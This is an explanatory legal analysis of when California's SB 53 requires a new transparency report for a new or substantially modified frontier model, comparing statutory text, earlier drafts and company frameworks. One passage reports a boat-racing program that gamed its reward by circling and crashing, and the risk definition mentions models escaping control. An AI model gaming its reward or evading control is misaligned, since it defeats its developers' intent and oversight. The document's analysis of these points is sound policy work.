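# What counts as a new or substantially modified frontier model under California's SB 53

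## What does SB 53 require when a frontier model is released?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) addresses the risks of the most powerful AI models, mainly by requiring public disclosure. A company that releases such a model must publish a report about it, and the largest companies must also summarize their assessments of whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The duty covers first releases and later versions that differ enough from the original. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which later versions qualify.

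OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes a typical case in an entry dated 28 May 2026. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model already available in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's programming interface, to make its answers easier to read, with fewer long bullet lists, and its conversation more natural. The model kept its name. If GPT-5.5 Instant took enough computing power to fall under SB 53, the question is whether OpenAI had to publish a new report or whether the report on the original release was enough. A change of style looks minor, but a developer could also keep a model's name after an update that made it much better at writing software or planning laboratory work.

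Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group, whose June 2025 report supplied the principles for SB 53. Those principles rest on the reasoning that lawmakers know too little about AI risks to write detailed safety rules, but that waiting until they know more is also dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, described SB 53 as a solution to this problem, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government gains the means to check their claims. This approach depends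 on regular disclosures, and the rule about releases determines when many of them are due.

### Weights, training and scaffolds

A frontier model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces from a given input. Training adjusts these weights. The first large training run, pre-training, uses an enormous body of text and other data to make the model better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use, since it may well follow a question with another question instead of answering it.

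Post-training is all the training after that first run. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards some results over others. For example, a model learning to program might earn a reward each time its code passes a test. The model can also learn behavior the developer never intended. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a boat-racing program that Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, once worked on. The program learned to drive in circles in a harbor, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this earned more points than winning the race. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning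 both change the weights, and a developer can do more of either long after a model's release.

A scaffold is software around a model, such as tools it can call, a memory of earlier work, and a control loop that feeds its output back in so it can continue a long task. Adding a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, but it can greatly change what the model accomplishes. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* (2026) listed an update to GPT-6 Pro with better tool use and several agents working in parallel on parts of one task. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human help. OpenAI listed these features without describing the engineering behind them. A developer could get such results from new software, further training, or both, and a user would have a hard time telling which.

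### Which models and companies are covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out its definitions in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. A frontier model must first be a foundation model, which means it is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system that only forecasts the weather would not qualify, no matter how much computing power was used to train it.

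The other condition is that training took more than 10^26 computing operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to do that many. The count includes pre-training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. So if a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model, even though neither stage alone exceeds the threshold.

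This threshold measures the computing power used to train a model, which is a rough proxy for danger because an equally capable model trained with less computing power falls outside the law. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require more legislation. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the coverage definitions every year and recommend changes, but it cannot make those changes itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but amendments removed that power, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted.

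A frontier developer is a person, in the legal sense that includes companies, who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A company that starts a training run intending to use more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the start of the run. Paying for access to someone else's model and building a product on it does not make a company a frontier developer, because the company has not trained a model.

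A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company counts as large. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up that took in $400 million in 2025 keeps the lighter duties throughout 2026, even if its revenue quadruples that year. The bill originally set the threshold at $100 million.

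### The transparency report

Section 22757.12(c) requires a report when a developer deploys "a new frontier model" or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means, roughly, making it available to outsiders for something other than developing or evaluating it. SB 53 does not define "new" or "substantially modified".

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must then publish a transparency report with seven pieces of information:

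- the developer's website
- a way for a person to get in touch with the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it supports, such as text, images or sound
- its intended uses
- any restrictions or conditions that apply generally to its use

Most of the seven items are what a customer would expect on a product page. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the disclosure a "high-level transparency report", and a developer could fit it on a single sheet. None of the items is an assessment of danger. The closest are the intended uses and the restrictions, from which a reader might guess what worried the developer.

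A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to fulfill its frontier AI framework for that model. These four summaries contain nearly all the safety information the law requires at release. The framework is a separate published document in which the developer explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies and how it decides whether to release a model.

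"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes information that anyone could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and it excludes falls in share prices. The four summaries therefore need not mention the risk that a model will give bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, even though that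 risk is serious.

The summaries also depend heavily on what the developer chose to do. SB 53 prescribes no particular test or passing grade. The developer summarizes the assessments it conducts under its own framework, so a less thorough framework leads to a less informative report. The report requirement doesn't make outside evaluation mandatory, and a developer that used no outside evaluators could satisfy that item by disclosing that. Still, the public learns which tests the company ran and the results, and can compare companies.

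Developers can publish the required information in a system card or model card instead of a separate report. Large laboratories were already publishing these documents, which accompany a release and describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A system card that doesn't address catastrophic risk would not meet the requirement that large developers include the four summaries.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, shows how much such a document can contain. Anthropic introduced the model as "an upgrade to Claude Opus 5" and tested it under its own frameworks. It concluded that Opus 5.5 has capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards already in use on two other models. It also found the model far from able to substitute for the company's own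 research scientists and engineers, and external testing was consistent with that conclusion. In tests as an agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. People deciding whether to rely on Opus 5.5, and legislators who want to know what current models can do, could not have learned much of this from the previous model's card.

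The developer must publish the report on its website "before, or concurrently with" the deployment. The report and the model may go online together, but a report published a week later is late. SB 53 imposes no waiting period, and no agency has to read or approve the report before the model is deployed. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

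### What depends on the trigger

If a change to a model does not trigger SB 53's release requirements, the developer does not have to publish a new account of the model's risks when it releases the changed version. The old report can stay on the website, even though it describes the earlier version. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced an update that made the model's answers more focused and had it offer a correction where just agreeing with the user would not help. If GPT-5.6 Sol is a frontier model and the update was a substantial modification, OpenAI had to publish a report with all four summaries. Otherwise, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish anything when it released the update, even the announcement.

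Other parts of the law still apply in between, but they serve different purposes. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, but this review concerns their general methods more than any one model. They must also send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but those summaries cover the company's internal use of its models and are exempt from public records requests. Reports of critical safety incidents come after something has gone wrong. Less information is at stake for a frontier developer below the revenue line, because its report would have contained only the seven basic items.

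A large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, or publishes one that does not comply, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty in court. The penalty section, 22757.15, applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report breaks the law but faces no fine under that section. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the reduction among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

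## What do "new" and "substantially modified" mean in the statute?

Section 22757.11 of SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "frontier model", "deploy" and "property", but not "new", "version" or "substantially modified". The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses "substantially modified" three times without explaining it. Two uses are in the rule on transparency reports, one for all frontier developers and one for large ones. The third is in the requirements for a large developer's frontier AI framework, which must describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a report.

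When a statute leaves a word undefined, courts generally start from its ordinary meaning and then look at the surrounding text and the law's purpose. In ordinary English, "substantially" can refer to the amount of a change or to its importance, and with AI models these often differ. A developer might adjust billions of weights very slightly and get a model that users can't tell from the old one. Or it might use a short fine-tuning run to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

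"Substantially modified" cannot mean just whatever a developer defines it to mean in its framework. Every frontier developer must report on substantially modified models, but only large ones must have a framework, so on that reading the phrase would have no meaning for smaller developers.

### "New" against "modified"

SB 53 requires the same report by the same deadline whether a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Anthropic, for example, called Claude Opus 5.5 an upgrade to Claude Opus 5. Lawyers could debate whether such an upgrade is a new model, but the answer would rarely matter under SB 53.

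The line between substantial and insubstantial modifications matters far more, because a developer owes a full report for a substantial modification and nothing for a lesser one, not even a short notice of what changed or an amendment to the old report. A low threshold would require developers to write full reports on minor updates, but a high one would let a model change a good deal while the public relies on an old description.

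The word "new" does matter in one case, when a developer makes a slight change to a model and sells the result under a new name. Because "substantially" qualifies only "modified", a new model needs a report however little it differs from the last one. The developer must therefore publish a report if the result is a new model, but not if it is a slightly modified version of the old one. This probably won't cause much trouble in practice, since large developers usually publish a system card with a named release anyway.

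The statute also doesn't specify which version the developer should compare the modified model with. The "existing frontier model" could be the version described in the last report or the version in service the day before. After ten small updates, a model may differ only slightly from the previous version but substantially from the original. Comparing it with the last reported version better fits the law's purpose, because that is the version the public has information about.

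### Clues elsewhere in the text

The most promising clue is in the definition of "frontier model", where the rule for counting computing power, section 22757.11(i)(2), lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with "other material modifications". The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves material modifications. If "material" means about the same as "substantial", every round of fine-tuning produces a substantially modified model, and the developer must produce a report whenever it deploys one.

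That reading probably goes too far. The Legislature used two different words in one short law, and courts usually presume that different words have different meanings. The two rules also serve different purposes. The counting rule determines which models are large enough for the law to cover, and including all later training requires only some bookkeeping from the developer. Reporting on all later training would take much more work, and the public would often learn nothing of interest. Developers also use fine-tuning for a great many of their updates, so if all of it were substantial, the word "substantially" would exclude very little.

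The counting rule does at least show that the Legislature regarded later training as a way of modifying a model, so a developer could not plausibly argue that a fine-tuned model is unmodified. The remaining question is how much modification counts as substantial. The word "material" may help a little there too. In SB 53 it describes risks, false statements, and changes to a framework that a developer must publish and justify within 30 days. Lawyers commonly use the word for facts that would affect a reasonable person's decision. If a court did apply that meaning to the report rule, it would ask how important a change is, and the amount of training would be only part of the answer.

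What counts as a modification also depends on what counts as a "model". SB 53 defines an artificial intelligence model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A system usually has several parts, so on a broad reading the model could include software around the weights, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Replacing the filter would then modify the model.

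Other provisions fit a narrower reading. A "model weight" is defined as a numerical parameter "in a frontier model", so the weights are part of the model, and the definition mentions no other part. Deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software", so whatever software a customer attaches is separate from the model. The definition of catastrophic risk likewise excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The narrower reading fits more of the text, although the word "system" leaves room for an argument about scaffolds.

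### How SB 1047 treated modified models

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with modified models in much more detail. It would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophic harm, so it had to specify who was responsible for a model after someone else had altered it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, shows two attempts to do this.

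Before the hearing, the bill treated any copy of a model, altered or not, as a "derivative model" unless someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. The committee's amendments replaced this ratio with a fixed number. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would create another "covered model", and fine-tuning it with fewer would create only a "covered model derivative". The two thresholds are close for an original trained with 10^26 operations, since 25 percent of that is 2.5 × 10^25. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, the old threshold would have been 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the fixed number.

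The amendments also closed a loophole. The earlier text exempted derivative models from most of the bill's requirements but did not require that someone other than the original developer own or operate them. The committee pointed out that a developer could have trained a model, copied it unaltered to different hardware, and claimed the exemption for the copy.

One provision in the amended text came close to addressing the question that SB 53 now raises. It required a developer to certify its compliance to the state within 30 days of first offering a covered model or a derivative to the public, but exempted derivatives if the developer had already filed a certificate for the underlying model. A developer that had certified its own model would therefore not have needed a new certificate after fine-tuning it with less than 3 × 10^25 operations.

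The committee's staff doubted that the number was sensible. They cited leaked figures that put GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, but warned that the figures might be unreliable. OpenAI told customers that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of the original training data. The change might be harmless, such as making the model more polite, but the comparison shows that a developer can alter a model's behavior with a tiny fraction of the computing power in the bill's threshold. The amendments would have let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, revise the numbers starting in 2027.

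SB 1047 also defined "post-training modification" very broadly. The term covered changing a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing safeguards, and combining it with other software. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, so he already had a definition that reached well beyond the weights when he drafted SB 53, but the enacted law contains nothing like it. The Legislature may have rejected such a broad definition, or the definition may just have been less useful in a shorter bill with fewer duties.

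### The drafts of SB 53

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the 2025 law as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, with duties that apply mostly at deployment. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's compute threshold for fine-tuned derivatives and instead uses the undefined phrase "substantially modified", which was in the bill by 8 July 2025.

The July draft gave a stronger hint about what "substantially modified" means than the final law does. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to explain how they determine when a model has changed enough "to conduct additional assessments and publish a transparency report". A change that required new risk assessments would also have required a new report, which suggests that the drafters were thinking about changes in risk. The final law mentions only the disclosures.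 This deletion weakens the evidence, but the drafters may not have changed their minds about the threshold, since the September amendments simplified the disclosure requirements generally.

Another clause in the July draft suggests a somewhat lower threshold. It allowed a developer to reuse its earlier explanation for deploying a model if the rationale had "not materially changed for the new deployment". The drafters evidently expected some reports to give the same case for release as before, which implies that a modification could be substantial even if the developer's reasoning about risk had not changed. The final law omits this clause too, but it does not prevent a developer from repeating passages that are still true.

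The committee added the counting rule's language about "other material modifications" in its July amendments, as part of the definition of a "large developer". The bill already contained "substantially modified", and the committee did not change that phrase. So the counting rule began as a way to decide which companies the law covered, and there is no sign that anyone wrote it to explain when a report is due.

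Nobody seems to have proposed a definition of either term. The committee's July and September analyses contain none, and the September analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses restates the trigger without comment. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies criticized other terms at length as vague, namely "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incidents" and "dangerous capabilities". The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected to detailed reports on new or substantially modified models, but its complaint was that publication would expose business strategies and weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

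By September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups were also using the phrase. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they asked the Legislature to make clear that a developer's obligations do not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". They wanted to clarify who is responsible for a modified model and did not ask how much modification counts as substantial. The final law has no express exclusion of this kind, but its counting rule refers to modifications that "the developer applies", words that were not in the July version.

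Most short summaries of the bill left out modified models. The committee wrote of a transparency report "for each released model", and Anthropic, in its letter of support, mentioned reports before the deployment of "powerful new models". The Future of Privacy Forum, explaining the law after Newsom signed it, wrote that developers must report before deploying a frontier model. A court should not put much weight on this shorthand, particularly since both legislative analyses repeat the full phrase when they list the bill's provisions. But it suggests that people in 2025 were picturing separate products with launch dates and gave less thought to a model that keeps changing while in service.

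### The definition in the training-data law

California had already defined almost the same phrase in AB 2013, a 2024 law on training data. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation of the data they used, including whether they bought or licensed it and whether it contains personal information. According to AGORA's summary, developers had to post this documentation by 1 January 2026 and must do so before each new release or substantial modification.

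Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* defines a substantial modification as any update to a generative AI product, such as a new version or release, that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The definition expressly covers changes that come from fine-tuning or retraining. Whether fine-tuning qualifies depends on how much it changes what the product does, regardless of how long it takes.

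There is a respectable case for using AB 2013's definition in SB 53. The same Legislature passed the two laws about a year apart, for an overlapping group of companies, and both require a developer to post documentation on its website before or at a release. Legislators voting on SB 53 also had the earlier rule in front of them, since the bill's digest begins by describing AB 2013 as existing law, including its requirement for substantial modifications. Courts often read laws on the same subject together, and using one test for both documents would be convenient for developers.

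The two laws also share a definition of AI. Counsel Stack's *CIV Code § 3110* (2024) defines "artificial intelligence" as an engineered or machine-based system, in the same words that SB 53 uses to define "artificial intelligence model". This supports reading the laws together. It also suggests that the drafters of SB 53 used a standard definition, and so may not have chosen the word "system" to settle whether a model includes the software around it.

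The arguments against borrowing AB 2013's definition are at least as good. The definitions in section 3110 apply "for purposes of this title", meaning that part of the Civil Code, and SB 53 is in the Business and Professions Code. The Legislature knew the definition existed and could easily have copied it or referred to it, but did neither. AB 2013 also regulates a "system or service", while SB 53 regulates a model, so importing the whole definition could make a redesigned app count as a modified frontier model.

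The laws also have different purposes, since AB 2013 informs people about training data and SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk. An update that made a model answer twice as fast would materially change its performance, but everything the last report said about weapons or cyberattacks might still be correct. A court could reasonably treat section 3110 as evidence that "substantial modification" normally refers to what changes for the user, but not as SB 53's definition.

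### Five possible tests

A developer or a court could judge whether a modification is substantial by looking at the model's weights, the computing power used to change it, its capabilities, its risks, or its name. The bill's findings offer some help in choosing among these tests. The Legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was needed to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information". These aims conflict, because the tests that are easiest to apply in the same way to every company tend to be poor guides to whether an old report is still accurate.

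A change in weights is the most literal kind of modification, and comparing two weight files is a good way to test whether someone has modified a model at all. But this test can't establish whether the model was "substantially" modified, because even trivial fine-tuning changes weights, and the number of changed weights is a bad measure of what has changed in use. The Legislature also used the term "model weight" in the provisions on security and incidents but left it out of the report rule.

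A test based on computing power has more support in the text, since SB 53 already uses computing power to decide which models are covered. A developer also knows roughly how much it has used before it deploys a model. But SB 53 sets no number for modifications, so a court would have to invent one. Even a well-chosen number would miss changes that take little computing power but have large effects, the problem the committee's staff identified in SB 1047. A very large amount of further training is good evidence of a substantial modification, but a small amount isn't good evidence against one.

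A test based on capability fits the law's purpose more closely. The Legislature found that public trust would benefit from information about "frontier AI capabilities", and a large developer's framework must set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If an update carries a model over one of those thresholds, the modification is hard to call insubstantial. AB 2013's reference to functionality and performance also supports this test. The test's weakness is that some important changes add no capability. For example, an update might make a model help with a pathogen when it previously refused, without improving its grasp of biology.

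A risk test would catch that case. It also fits the four summaries and the July draft's reference to additional assessments. But it can't be the only test, because the report rule also applies to smaller developers, whose reports contain nothing about catastrophic risk. If one of them adds image generation to a model that could only write text, its published list of output types is wrong even if the model is no more dangerous. A test based only on risk is also somewhat circular, because the developer may have to do the assessment to find out whether it must report on one.

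The name of a model is the only one of the five that outsiders can always see. It fits the ordinary sense of a "new" model and the committee's phrase about each released model. It fails as a test of modification because the developer chooses the name. The words "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" would also add little if a report were due only when the name changed. Those words are most useful for models like GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI updated without renaming.

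On the reading that best fits the text and the findings, a modification is substantial when it makes the last report inaccurate or incomplete in a way that matters to its readers. For a large developer, this depends mostly on changes in capability and risk, with the amount of further training and any new name as evidence. For a smaller developer, it depends mostly on changes in uses, outputs and restrictions. This reading is less objective than a fixed number, and companies could apply it differently in good faith. It also depends on testing, since a developer that has not examined the changed model cannot know whether its old risk summaries still hold.

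## How do developers decide that a model has changed enough?

Developers don't need outside review of a model update before release, so they must decide for themselves whether the changed model needs a new transparency report. Section 22757.12(a)(6), as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to describe in its frontier AI framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

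The phrase "substantially modified enough" is clumsy because it could imply that some substantial modifications are too small to report, but the report rule makes no such exception. The clause is also oddly placed at the end of an item about how the developer revisits and updates its framework. A developer must therefore explain two different things under one heading, and it could easily explain when it will revise its safety policy but omit how it decides that a model has changed enough. Both explanations are mandatory because the framework must cover all ten topics on the statute's list. A large developer that leaves either one out has not published a compliant framework and could face a civil penalty.

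### Who sets the standard

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will publish a new report only when it gives a model a new name. It then makes an existing model much better at finding flaws in software, keeps the name, and doesn't publish a new report. If the Legislature left the standard to each developer, the developer has complied because it followed the method it described. But if (a)(6) only requires the developer to describe how it applies a standard set by law, a court could find the method wrong and conclude that the developer owed a report.

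The text of SB 53 gives some support for leaving the standard to developers. The developer "determines" when a model has changed enough, and the law provides no number or definition to apply. Similarly, in the rest of the framework, each company defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and chooses its own tests. It could also be unfair to penalize a company for a loose criterion. If the company had published the criterion and followed it for a year without any objection from the state, it could reasonably complain if the Attorney General then sought a penalty.

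However, "determine" often means "find out". Taxpayers determine how much tax they owe every year, but the tax authority can still find that they got it wrong. When the Legislature wanted to give developers a choice, it used plainer words. The framework must cover the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities, and a developer may send the state summaries about internal use on a "reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". The report rule contains no such phrase and applies to a substantially modified version of a model whether or not the developer considers it one.

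The penalty section supports the same conclusion. It lists failing to publish a required document and failing to comply with one's own framework as separate violations. If a developer's own criterion determined when a report was due, the two violations would nearly always occur together for modified models. The Legislature also instructed courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and in its findings it called for standardized and objective reporting, which would be hard to achieve if each company had its own trigger for reporting.

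The view that the law sets the standard is therefore stronger, particularly since smaller frontier developers must apply the same words without any framework. A court would probably still give a company's method some weight, because how much a model has changed is a technical judgment, the company has most of the evidence, and the court has no numerical threshold to apply instead. A developer that consistently applied a sensible published method would have a good chance in a close case, but one that looked only at model names probably would not.

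A developer that publishes no report because it sincerely misjudged an update could still be violating SB 53, since the law's good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so the developer could ask for a smaller one.

### The duty to follow one's own framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a specific promise in the framework can require more than the report rule does. For example, if a company commits to a new report whenever further training adds 10 percent to the computing power already used on a model, it must publish one after a 12 percent increase, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before.

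This gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises to reassess a model after "material" changes, or writes only that it "may" do so, keeps more freedom than one that names a percentage, and the Attorney General would find a breach harder to prove. A precise criterion also has advantages, since engineers know what to do and the company has evidence to show a court. Still, a cautious lawyer might prefer the vague wording.

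A developer can also loosen a criterion that turns out to be inconvenient. It must publish material changes within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to make them.

Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less don't need a framework. Like larger developers, they must decide which of their updates are substantial, but they don't have to tell anyone how they decide. The drafters may not have intended this gap. It came from late amendments, listed in a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025, that turned the bill's safety and security protocols into frameworks only large developers need and gave developers with less revenue a less stringent transparency report.

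Because of this gap, if a small company updates its model and publishes nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether the company decided the update was not substantial or never considered the question.

### Legal frameworks and voluntary policies

Companies were publishing safety policies before SB 53. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, traces the practice to September 2023 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies committed to publishing such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve had done so, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon.

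The older policies are a poor place to look for an answer to (a)(6), partly because they predate the final law. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between April and September 2025. The latest, Google DeepMind's, came out a week before Newsom signed SB 53, although an earlier draft of (a)(6) was public by July.

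Anthropic and OpenAI have since written separate documents for legal purposes. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. Its announcement of the framework describes the risks covered, the tiers for evaluating capabilities, and the approach to safeguards, security and incidents, but gives no criterion for when a model counts as modified. Anthropic also proposed there that federal law require companies to update a model's system card if they substantially modify the model, but did not define "substantially modify." In June, Anthropic (2026) issued a policy proposal that also addresses what developers should publish.

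A company's duty to comply under SB 53 applies to the document it designates as its framework, so the choice of document matters. Anthropic's voluntary policy commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. These reports could reveal a series of small updates that together changed a model a great deal. But Anthropic designated the other document as its framework, so California probably could not penalize it for missing a Risk Report. Anthropic also revises the voluntary policy often. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026, two more versions in April and another in May, and the policy has since reached version 3.4.

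OpenAI made a similar division with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. According to OpenAI (2026), its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations. It is explicitly OpenAI's framework for SB 53, and it also serves as the public summary of the company's safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for AI models.

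### What prompts a new report

Of the frameworks from OpenAI, Meta and xAI, Meta's comes closest to a direct answer. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to publishing a "preparedness report" when it releases a model pre-trained from scratch. Meta will also publish one for a significant update to a released model if the update involves a substantial increase in computing power or the model has crossed a relevant risk threshold. A significant change also calls for a report if it materially increases capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Meta's examples of such changes include new tools, new scaffolds, and new kinds of input or output.

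Meta also accounts for many small updates, at least for computing power. It compares the computing power behind an update with the cumulative amount used for the last version that had a published report, so small updates add up. Suppose that version took 2 × 10^26 operations and Meta then made five updates of 10^25 operations each. Each update would add 5 percent or less to the version just before it, but the fifth would bring the total increase since the last reported version to 25 percent. Meta does not specify whether 25 percent is substantial.

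Some changes fall outside these criteria. Meta presumes that a "non-material" modification inherits the risk rating of the underlying model, even if it increases a dangerous capability somewhat, and requires no new report for it. The criteria also mainly concern added computing power and capability, so they fit poorly with an update that only makes a model refuse fewer dangerous requests. That case might fall under Meta's separate promise to update an existing report when circumstances materially alter its earlier risk assessment. Meta's examples of such circumstances are a major incident and a move from restricted access to an open release.

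Meta promises preparedness reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which is looser than SB 53, which requires a transparency report before or at deployment. Where SB 53 applies, Meta must meet the law's earlier deadline.

OpenAI's framework does not use the words "substantially modified", so its criterion is harder to find. OpenAI equates the "Model Reports" it prepares for the EU with SB 53's transparency reports, but its rule for updating them applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI will update such a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for considering the model's risks acceptable has been "materially undermined". This could happen, for example, if further post-training materially changed the model's capabilities, or if OpenAI built the model into its products in a way that materially increased the risk.

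Limiting the rule to EU models may exclude few models in practice, since a company that sells a model in both Europe and California will often have to follow both sets of rules. A bigger problem is that the rule fits the EU's requirements better than California's. Suppose an update makes a model far better at cyberattacks, but OpenAI concludes that its safeguards still keep the risk acceptable. The basis for accepting the risk arguably still holds, so the rule may not require OpenAI to update its report. Yet the old report would be badly out of date about what the model can do, and the modification is hard to call insubstantial.

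OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. SB 53 does not contain the last two exceptions, so a substantially modified model needs a report even if its replacement is due in three weeks or the modification made it safer. The six-month interval could also delay a report. If OpenAI substantially modified a model two months after a check and waited for the next one, the report would be four months late.

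OpenAI may also conduct "light touch" evaluations, which are smaller than a full risk assessment, to find out whether a report needs an update or a model needs more safeguards. The two occasions it lists are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. This is closer to what (a)(6) requires, because OpenAI would test the changed model before deciding whether to report on it. Unlike the main rule on updates, this passage is not limited to EU models. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these evaluations, and it does not specify what result would require a new report.

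xAI's approach is much the same. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, the company promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It may also run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, after a serious incident, when a new use of the model materially increases risk, or when it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has materially changed. Like OpenAI, it would use the results to decide whether a report needs an update. The resemblance probably comes from the EU code, which both companies were trying to satisfy.

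xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version it replaced, opens with a statement that it complies with SB 53. In it, xAI lists benchmark results "upon new major releases" among the information it may publish. It does not explain there what makes a release major, and a company that reported only on major releases could miss a substantial change to a model already in service.

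### Numbers and decision-makers

None of these companies gives a number for how much a model must change. The figures in their frameworks are mostly time intervals, which the table includes along with the other main points of comparison.

| Company | What can lead to a new or updated report | Numbers | Who decides | Does it explain when a modified model needs a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | New pre-training; a significant update with substantially more computing power or a crossed risk threshold; a significant change that materially increases dangerous capabilities | None for the size of a change | The Director of Alignment and Risk, supervised by the Chief AI Officer | Largely, though its main terms are vague |
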